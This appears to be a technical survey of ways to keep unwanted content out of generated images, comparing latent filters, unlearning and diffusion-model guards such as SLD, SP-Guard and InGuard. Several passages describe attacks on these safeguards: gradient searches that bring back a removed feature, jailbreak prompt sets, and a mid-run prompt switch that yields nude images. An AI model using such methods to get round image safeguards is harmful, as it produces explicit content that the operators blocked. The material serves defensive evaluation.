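A filter works only while its operator controls which latent vectors reach the generator. Retraining or fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so a developer can train it to stop producing unwanted features, such as hats, before giving it to another firm, and needn't rely on that firm to run a filter.

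Retraining or fine-tuning a shared model changes it for every customer, which can be a disadvantage. If the provider removes hats from the model, a fashion company that wants hats loses them too. A customer's own filter affects only that customer's images, and the customer can change the threshold without asking the provider. A customer who finds the provider's rules too loose can also use a filter to enforce stricter ones.

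Changing the weights gives partial protection even when users can choose latent vectors. Moon and colleagues tested this with a Progressive GAN they had modified to remove bangs. Starting from 10,000 random vectors, they used a classifier and the generator's gradients to search nearby for vectors that would produce bangs.

| Generator | Bangs before the search | Bangs after the search |
|---|---|---|
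| Original | 3.54% | 14.28% |
| After feature unlearning | 0.96% | 5.54% |

The changed generator was harder to exploit than the original, but under attack it produced bangs more often than the original did in normal use. The search also made the images worse, raising the changed generator's FID from 24.00 to 38.39. The search uses gradients, so someone without the weights couldn't run it directly, though a proxy like Hijack-GAN's might approximate it.

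With either method, an operator can prevent such searches by drawing the latent vectors itself and keeping them secret. Under these conditions, a latent filter can be safer than a retrained or fine-tuned generator whose users choose their own vectors.

### Can a removed feature come back?

Someone who has the changed weights can also train them further, and training can easily add a feature. The first stage of Adapt-then-Unlearn uses tens or hundreds of examples to turn an ordinary generator into one that makes only undesired images. Tiwary and colleagues started from the original generator, not one that had already unlearned the feature, but someone with the changed weights and a few pictures of hats could try the same thing.

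How quickly a model relearns a removed feature can indicate whether its weights still contain information about it. *UNO* compared how unlearned models and models retrained only on the data to be kept responded to training on the forgotten data. If unlearning had removed the information, the unlearned model should need at least as much training as the retrained one to recover it.

On MNIST, the unlearned model recovered the forgotten images more slowly than the retrained model, which suggests that unlearning had removed the information. On CelebA, however, it recovered them faster, which suggests that the information was still in the weights even though the model had stopped producing those images.

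*UNO* applied its own unlearning method to VAEs and diffusion transformers, so the results don't show how quickly bangs would return in the GANs above. They do show that a low rate of undesired images doesn't prove a weight change is permanent. A provider that releases its weights would need to run its own relearning test before promising that the feature is gone. If it keeps the weights private, customers can't retrain them, and the main risk is that its own later fine-tuning could bring the feature back by accident. The provider should therefore count undesired images again after every update, as the user of a latent filter should.

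## Does the approach carry over to diffusion and text-to-image models?

A latent filter like FAST needs an input vector that largely determines whether the unwanted feature appears. In a text-to-image diffusion model, the prompt and the many denoising steps also shape the image. For this reason, Panda and AP doubted that their method would carry over unchanged, though they did not test this.

Later methods for diffusion and text-to-image models still use feature directions, scores and thresholds, but apply them instead to the encoded prompt, the model's predictions during denoising, or the half-finished image. Several work fairly well, though nearly all require control of the text encoder or the generation loop, which a customer of a closed service doesn't have.

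### Why the starting noise is hard to filter

A text-to-image generator takes a prompt $c$ as well as $z$, which is now the starting noise, so $x=G(z,c)$. Which noise vectors give undesired images therefore depends on the prompt. The same noise may give a bare head for "a man at a desk" and a woolly hat for "a man in the snow". A filter would need a separate direction and threshold for each prompt, or a way to predict them from the prompt.

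The prompt also determines what share of noise vectors the filter must reject. With a harmless prompt, few vectors produce an unwanted image, so the filter rarely has to redraw. If the prompt asks for the unwanted content itself, such as a hat, nearly all vectors produce it, and the filter would redraw almost indefinitely. The only sensible options are then to refuse the prompt or change it.

Another difficulty is the number of random inputs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts a 512 by 512 pixel picture from four 64 by 64 grids of random numbers, or 16,384 in total, compared with 512 for StyleGAN2. The effect can be roughly estimated by repeating the earlier calculation for a feature in 5% of pictures. With 20 marks per group, the random error in the mean difference grows from about 7.2 to 40 units, while the true difference is still only 2.2. The estimated direction is about 87 degrees from the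 true one, and its AUC on new samples is 0.53, hardly better than chance. Matching the 0.68 predicted for the face generator would take about 640 marks per group, and the user would have to collect them again for every prompt. Even this estimate assumes that a flat boundary separates the two groups.

Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, describe a step of a common sampler as a draw from a normal distribution:

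$$x_{t-1}=m_t+\sigma\,n_t,$$

where the mean $m_t$ depends on the current half-finished picture and $n_t$ is new random noise. If $\sigma=0$, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the picture. If $\sigma>0$, two runs from the same starting noise can end in different pictures. Over 50 steps, the model would then use about 800,000 random numbers, and a filter on the starting noise would see only the first 16,384.

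### How much does the starting noise decide?

The noise affects whether an unsafe picture appears. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "a beautiful woman" can lead Stable Diffusion to draw a nude. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a safety system from Alibaba, mentions an earlier test set that includes a prompt only if at least four of five pictures made from it were unsafe. One picture per prompt would have been enough if the prompt alone determined whether the result was unsafe.

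The noise's influence may be hard to detect early, however. Many current image models are flow models, and the way they learn shows why. In training, a flow model sees mixtures of noise $z$ and an encoded real picture $y$,

$$y_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,y,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the picture). It learns to predict the difference $v=y-z$. If its prediction at some step is $\hat v$, anyone with access to that step can estimate the finished picture:

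$$\hat y=y_t+(1-t)\,\hat v.$$

At the first step, $t=0$ and the model's only inputs are the noise $z$ and the prompt $c$. Training pairs each picture with independently drawn noise, so the noise contains no information about which picture it belongs to. The best prediction is therefore $\hat v=m(c)-z$, where $m(c)$ is the average encoded picture for the prompt. The noise then cancels out of the estimate, $\hat y=z+m(c)-z=m(c)$. Real models only approximate this, and models further trained to generate pictures in very few steps may not follow it.

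*InGuard* reports that a detector using these estimates is already informative after the first step. By the calculation above, most of that information should come from the prompt. The detector could therefore recognise a dangerous request immediately, but it would need later steps to tell whether the sampled noise will lead to an unwanted image.

An attack experiment suggests that the prompt can also override earlier steps in the run. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, started Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a harmless prompt and switched to a matching prompt for nudity partway through. When they switched with 15 of the 50 steps left, 65% of the final pictures were unsafe, and with 25 steps left, 72% were. The starting noise was the same before and after the switch, so a filter that had approved it for the harmless prompt would have given no protection.

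The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because Han and Lee also added a small disturbance, optimised to make the result unsafe, to the half-finished picture. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) cites other work that found that prompts mainly influence the early steps, so the disturbance may explain part of the effect of the late switch.

### Changing the encoded prompt

Before a text-to-image model generates an image, a text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. Embeddings can have feature directions too. Li and colleagues first tried the simplest one, found by subtracting the embedding of "a person" from that of "a person wearing clothes". This resembles FAST's mean difference but uses two phrases instead of 40 pictures. Adding the result to another prompt's embedding affected nudity, but it also changed other attributes and gave pictures very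 different from the originals, so entanglement is a problem here too.

Their improved method learns the direction from the image model's own predictions. Write $\epsilon(z_t)$ for the noise the model predicts in a half-finished picture $z_t$ without a prompt, and $\epsilon(z_t,c)$ for its prediction with prompt $c$. To move away from a concept $c_o$, such as nudity, Li and colleagues define a target prediction that leans the opposite way:

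$$\psi=\epsilon(z_t)-w\bigl[\epsilon(z_t,c_o)-\epsilon(z_t)\bigr],$$

where $w$ sets the strength. They then look for the one vector $d$ that, when added to the embedding of a neutral prompt such as "a person", brings the model's prediction as close as possible to this target:

$$d^*=\arg\min_d\sum_{t}\bigl\lVert\epsilon(z_t,c+d)-\psi\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The same vector can then shift any prompt, including one with no suspicious words. Li and colleagues report that this substantially reduces explicit images. Finding the vector requires gradients through the image model, but applying it takes a single addition. A provider could therefore calculate the vector once and let customers add it to their prompts, if the interface accepted embeddings instead of words.

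InGuard adjusts only the prompts that need it. A small classifier reads the embeddings and grades each prompt for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The system refuses the worst prompts and leaves harmless ones alone. For those in between, a component called SAGE edits the embeddings in three steps:

1. It selects words for the detected risk, such as "blood" and "corpse" for gore, and computes the part of embedding space that their embeddings span.
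2. It replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt in turn and encodes the prompt again. From the change, it estimates how much that token contributes to the risk.
3. It blends each token's original embedding $p_i$ with a cleaned version $\hat p_i$, from which it has removed the part that lies in the risky space:

$$\tilde p_i=(1-\gamma_i)\,p_i+\gamma_i\,\hat p_i .$$

The weight $\gamma_i$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the token's risk score increases, and equals 0.5 at the threshold. An earlier method, SAFREE, uses a hard threshold, so a small difference in risk score can decide whether a token keeps its full meaning or loses all of its risky part.

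On five current open models, SAGE made 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures safe, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE. SAGE also altered fewer harmless pictures (1.2% to 7.5%, compared with 2.6% to 10.0%). These are useful gains, but SAGE still failed on seven in ten unsafe pictures from HunyuanImage-2.1, the model on which both methods did worst. A picture also counts as a success if it became safe, even if it no longer shows what the user asked for.

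### Steering the denoising steps

Other methods leave the prompt's embedding unchanged and change what the model does with it. A diffusion model normally makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. This is called classifier-free guidance. Write $\Delta_p=\epsilon(z_t,p)-\epsilon(z_t)$ for the direction in which the prompt $p$ pushes the picture, and $\Delta_S$ for the direction of a text $S$ that describes unsafe content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), introduced in 2022, subtracts some of the unsafe direction:

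$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+g\,\bigl(\Delta_p-\mu\,\Delta_S\bigr).$$

Here $g$ is the usual guidance strength, and $\mu$ is a weight for each entry of the half-finished picture. The method needs only a written description of what to avoid, with no training or labeled examples. But it needs a third prediction at every step, so it takes more computation than ordinary guidance.

Yu and Moon, who propose a rival method, argue that SLD chooses its weights badly. They give the weight as

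$$\mu=\min\bigl(1,\;s\,\lvert\Delta_p-\Delta_S\rvert\bigr)$$

wherever $\Delta_p-\Delta_S$ is below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere, with $s$ as a strength setting. The weight grows as the prompt and the unsafe text become *less* alike. If a user typed the unsafe text itself as the prompt, the two directions would coincide and the weight would be exactly 0. The limit of 1 also prevents SLD from pushing harder against very unsafe prompts.

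Their own method, SP-Guard, spends the first ten steps measuring the cosine similarity between the prompt's direction and that of each unsafe concept. The average for the closest concept becomes a risk score $P$ for the whole prompt. This resembles FAST's projection score, but it compares two directions predicted by the model instead of comparing the starting noise with a direction learned from pictures. SP-Guard then sets

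$$\mu=\lambda(t)\cdot\max(0,P)\cdot M .$$

The mask $M$ equals 1 plus the size of the local similarity in the tenth of entries where the unsafe direction is strongest, and 0 elsewhere. The factor $\lambda(t)$ is 4 after the first ten steps and drops to 1 later, because strong guidance near the end can leave visible flaws. When $\lambda(t)$ is 4, a risk score and local similarity of 0.5 each give a weight of $4\times0.5\times1.5=3$. If both are 0.1, the weight is only $4\times0.1\times1.1=0.44$.

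Yu and Moon compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the table, "ordinary" prompts come from I2P, a collection of real user prompts that often lead to unsafe pictures, and "attack" prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, a method for getting around safety measures. LPIPS measures how different a picture looks from the one the unprotected model would have made. The last two columns show the effects on harmless prompts, using FID, measured against real photographs, and the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts (higher is better).

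| Method | Unsafe, ordinary | Unsafe, attack | LPIPS, ordinary | FID, harmless | CLIP, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.2% | 78.5% | | 19.4 | 0.310 |
| Negative prompt | 14.7% | 72.7% | 0.45 | 24.7 | 0.301 |
| SLD, weak | 19.5% | 74.7% | 0.17 | 20.7 | 0.308 |
| SLD, strong | 11.6% | 52.7% | 0.45 | 25.8 | 0.296 |
| SLD, maximum | 10.0% | 33.8% | 0.56 | 33.9 | 0.288 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 0.39 | 20.8 | 0.304 |

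SP-Guard's main advantage is that it harms ordinary use less. On ordinary prompts, it removed nearly as many unsafe pictures as SLD's maximum setting, but it raised the FID on harmless prompts by only 1.4, compared with 14.5 for SLD. SP-Guard also had a lower LPIPS than the two stronger SLD settings, though a low LPIPS is not always good, since a method that did nothing would score 0.

The results don't support Yu and Moon's broader claim that SP-Guard generates safer images than existing methods. SLD's maximum setting produced fewer unsafe images in three of their four tests. In one of these, which used attack prompts from MMA-Diffusion, SP-Guard produced unsafe images 48.6% of the time and SLD 41.9%. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

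Carvajal Reyes and colleagues think the signal should come from outside the image model, so that an independent classifier could regulate what the model draws. Their sampler estimates the finished picture at each step and scores the estimate with CLIP, a public model that places texts and images in the same space. The score is the cosine similarity between the picture and a forbidden phrase. If it reaches a threshold $\eta$, the sampler moves the estimate $\hat x_0$ a short way in the direction that lowers the score:

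$$\hat x_0\;\longrightarrow\;\hat x_0-\gamma\,\nabla\log p_h(\hat x_0),$$

where $p_h$ is the score and $\gamma$ the step size. Below the threshold, the sampler does nothing.

Of these methods, this one is the most similar to moving a latent vector in a GAN, since it also checks a score and corrects the image only when the score is too high. The portrait company could type "a person wearing a hat" instead of marking pictures, but it would need access to every step, and to gradients through CLIP and the decoder that turns the estimate into pixels. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues report less explicit content, a minor loss of image quality, and a negligible effect on pictures that needed no correction.

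### Checking the half-finished picture

A provider can also use the estimate of the finished picture to decide whether to continue generating it. The last part of InGuard is a network that checks this estimate slightly before the halfway point, without decoding it into pixels, and stops the run if it detects unsafe content. Like FAST, it rejects a picture before it is complete, but it uses the half-finished picture instead of the starting noise.

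The detector was almost as accurate as one that checked finished pictures. Its average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Stopping a run saved 50% to 56% of its steps.

The savings on all requests depend on how many runs it stops. Suppose that a service redraws after every rejection, that the detector stops a share $R$ of runs, and that each stopped run has used a fraction $h$ of its steps. The average cost per delivered picture, in full runs, is

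$$1+\frac{hR}{1-R}.$$

With $h=0.45$ and $R=0.8$, getting a safe picture takes 2.8 runs on average, compared with 5 for a check on finished pictures. But if only 3% of pictures are unsafe, the averages are 1.014 and 1.031 runs, so the detector saves less than 2%. These figures leave out the detector's own running time. They also assume that blocked pictures are redrawn, whereas InGuard returns no picture.

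The detector needs far more examples than FAST does. *InGuard* tested training sets of 5,000 to 50,000 generated pictures. Each picture takes 5 to 28 seconds to generate on the hardware used, so even the smallest set would take 7 to 39 hours on a single processor. Training the network first on encoded ordinary photographs, which are much quicker to prepare, helped most when there were few generated examples. For one model, 5,000 examples with this initial training gave about the same F1 score as 20,000 without it.

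The complete InGuard system combines the prompt classifier, SAGE and the detector. *InGuard* compares it with a conventional setup that classifies the prompt with a separate language model and then checks the finished picture. The table shows the ranges across the five models on a test set of mostly risky prompts.

| System | Requests with a safe outcome | Harmless requests blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
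| No protection | 44.3% to 56.7% | |
| Prompt and finished-picture checks | 97.0% to 98.8% | 9.3% to 10.6% |
| InGuard | 97.9% to 98.8% | 2.6% to 4.5% |

Many of the safe outcomes must have been refusals, which count as safe. On HunyuanImage-2.1, the share of safe outcomes rose from 44.3% to 97.9%, a gain of almost 54 percentage points. SAGE made only 30% of unsafe pictures safe on that model, which accounts for at most 17 points of the gain. InGuard must therefore have refused or stopped at least 37% of all requests. That may be the right response to a request for pornography, but it doesn't turn a risky request into a safe picture.

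The lower rate of blocked and altered requests is more impressive, though the comparison may favour InGuard. InGuard used separate thresholds for refusing prompts on each model, while the conventional system used the same ones throughout. A conventional system with better thresholds might have blocked fewer harmless requests.

Han and Lee use the estimate to steer the run instead of stopping it. A small network, the "safety probe", predicts from the estimate how unsafe the final picture will be. A second network then sets the strength of the intervention, from 0 (none) to 1. They trained the second network by reinforcement learning, in which it tried different strengths and was rewarded for safe, attractive pictures that matched their prompts and penalized for unnecessary intervention.

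The intervention resembles SLD's but is more selective. It changes an entry of the prediction only where the prompt and the unsafe text push in the same direction, and it uses the smaller of the two pushes. If the prompt pushes an entry by 0.3 and the unsafe text pushes it by 0.5, the amount available for removal is 0.3, or 0 if they push in opposite directions. The method then scales this amount by a fixed factor and the chosen strength. This prevents it from removing something the prompt did not introduce.

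The table shows the share of unsafe pictures from ordinary and attack prompts, along with two measures of quality.

| Method | SD 1.5, ordinary | SD 1.5, attack | SD 3.0, ordinary | SD 3.0, attack | FID, SD 1.5 | CLIP, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 41% | 49% | 44% | 52% | 14.4 | 0.33 |
| SLD, maximum | 23% | 20% | 24% | 25% | 18.8 | 0.29 |
| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 23% | 23% | 17.1 | 0.29 |
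| Han and Lee | 21% | 17% | 23% | 19% | 15.8 | 0.30 |

On ordinary prompts, the full method only ties with SAFREE, which needs no training, but it does better on attack prompts and damages image quality less. Its training rewards came from the same two image checkers that produced the unsafe rates in the table, so it could have learned to exploit their mistakes. Q16, an independent checker, still rated slightly fewer of its images unsafe on SD 1.5 with ordinary prompts (20%, compared with 23% for SAFREE). But the paper gives the full method's unsafe rate on SD 1.5 as 19% in one place and 21% in another, so differences of one or two points mean little.

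When Han and Lee intervened at every step instead of every fifth, the unsafe rate on SD 1.5 fell from 21% to 17%, while the time per picture rose from 2.05 to 4.35 seconds. Intervening every sixth step instead of every fifth raised the unsafe rate from 21% to 34%. That increase is surprisingly large for removing only one of nine interventions, and it suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings.

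Han and Lee also emphasise that their method resists the attack described earlier, in which someone changes the prompt and disturbs the picture during the run. With 25 steps left, their method's unsafe rate was 33%, against 58% for SLD. This matters if an attacker can interfere with a provider's run without controlling the safety system.

### Who can apply these methods?

None of these methods changes the image model's weights, but most need intermediate values that exist only inside the generation process, so they are not black-box methods.

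| Method | What the operator needs | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | A field for text to avoid | Customers, if the service offers the field |
| InGuard's prompt classifier | The text encoder and labelled prompts | The provider; customers can build a substitute |
| Li and colleagues' direction | Model weights to find it, embeddings to apply it | The provider, or customers who can submit embeddings |
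| SAGE | The text encoder and control of the embeddings | The provider, or customers who can submit embeddings |
| SLD and SP-Guard | Extra predictions at every step | Whoever runs the model |
| Carvajal Reyes and colleagues' sampler | Every step, plus gradients through the decoder and CLIP | Whoever runs the model |
| InGuard's detector | The estimate at one step and thousands of labelled examples | Whoever runs the model |
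| Han and Lee's steering | Predictions and estimates at repeated steps, plus training | Whoever runs the model |

SLD and SP-Guard are especially flexible for a provider whose customers have different rules, because the provider can forbid a new concept by adding a phrase. InGuard's classifiers cover only the categories in their training data, so they would need new examples to detect another category, such as hats.

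Someone who runs an open model can use all of these methods or fine-tune the weights. The choice depends on how often the rules change and how much delay per image is acceptable. A company that only rents a model would need the provider to offer these controls.

### What can a customer of a hosted service do?

The hosted services described earlier accept at most a seed, not the starting noise, so FAST's direction and projection score aren't available even if the noise encodes the feature.

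**Changing the words** is the simplest remaining option. The portrait company could ask for "a bare-headed person", or type "hat" into a negative-prompt field if there is one. Classifier-free guidance then uses the prediction for the negative prompt in place of the unprompted one, so the model moves away from "hat" at every step. In Yu and Moon's test, negative prompts cut unsafe pictures from ordinary prompts by about two fifths but barely helped against attack prompts. They also changed the pictures as much as SLD's strong setting did. The company controls its own prompts, so attacks matter less unless its customers can type their own.

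A customer can also check the prompt's embedding without the provider's help. InGuard's classifier works on embeddings from text encoders such as Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which anyone can download. A customer could run such an encoder, collect prompts that did and did not lead to unwanted pictures, and train a small classifier on their embeddings. The encoder needn't be the provider's own, because the classifier only has to predict which prompts lead to unwanted pictures.

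InGuard's results suggest that prompt classifiers can work well with enough data. Its classifiers wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 6.6% of harmless prompts, while conventional classifiers with at least ten times as many parameters flagged 8.0% and 13.1%. But a prompt classifier can't help a company that sends the same prompt every time, because the images then vary only with the noise.

**Reusing seeds** might help such a company. For a fixed prompt and settings, it can keep a list of seeds that gave acceptable pictures, but reusing them only reproduces pictures it already has. The list is more useful if the same seeds also tend to give bare heads with other prompts.

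The company could test this by running two prompts with the same 200 seeds. Suppose each prompt produces hats with about 20 of them. If a seed's tendency to produce hats doesn't carry over between prompts, the two lists of bad seeds should share about two by chance. An overlap of ten would be strong evidence that some noise tends to produce hats whatever the prompt. The company could then start new prompts from the seeds that produced no hats with either prompt. But reusing a short list would limit the variety of its pictures, and an update to the model could make the list useless.

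**Checking the finished picture** works with any prompt and any service, whatever the noise encodes. An accurate checker would also reject few pictures from harmless prompts, since in *InGuard*'s tests no group of these prompts gave risky pictures more than 3.2% of the time. A customer who can't see the noise, the embeddings or the denoising steps can combine this check with careful prompts, but this controls only the model's inputs and outputs, not its latent space.
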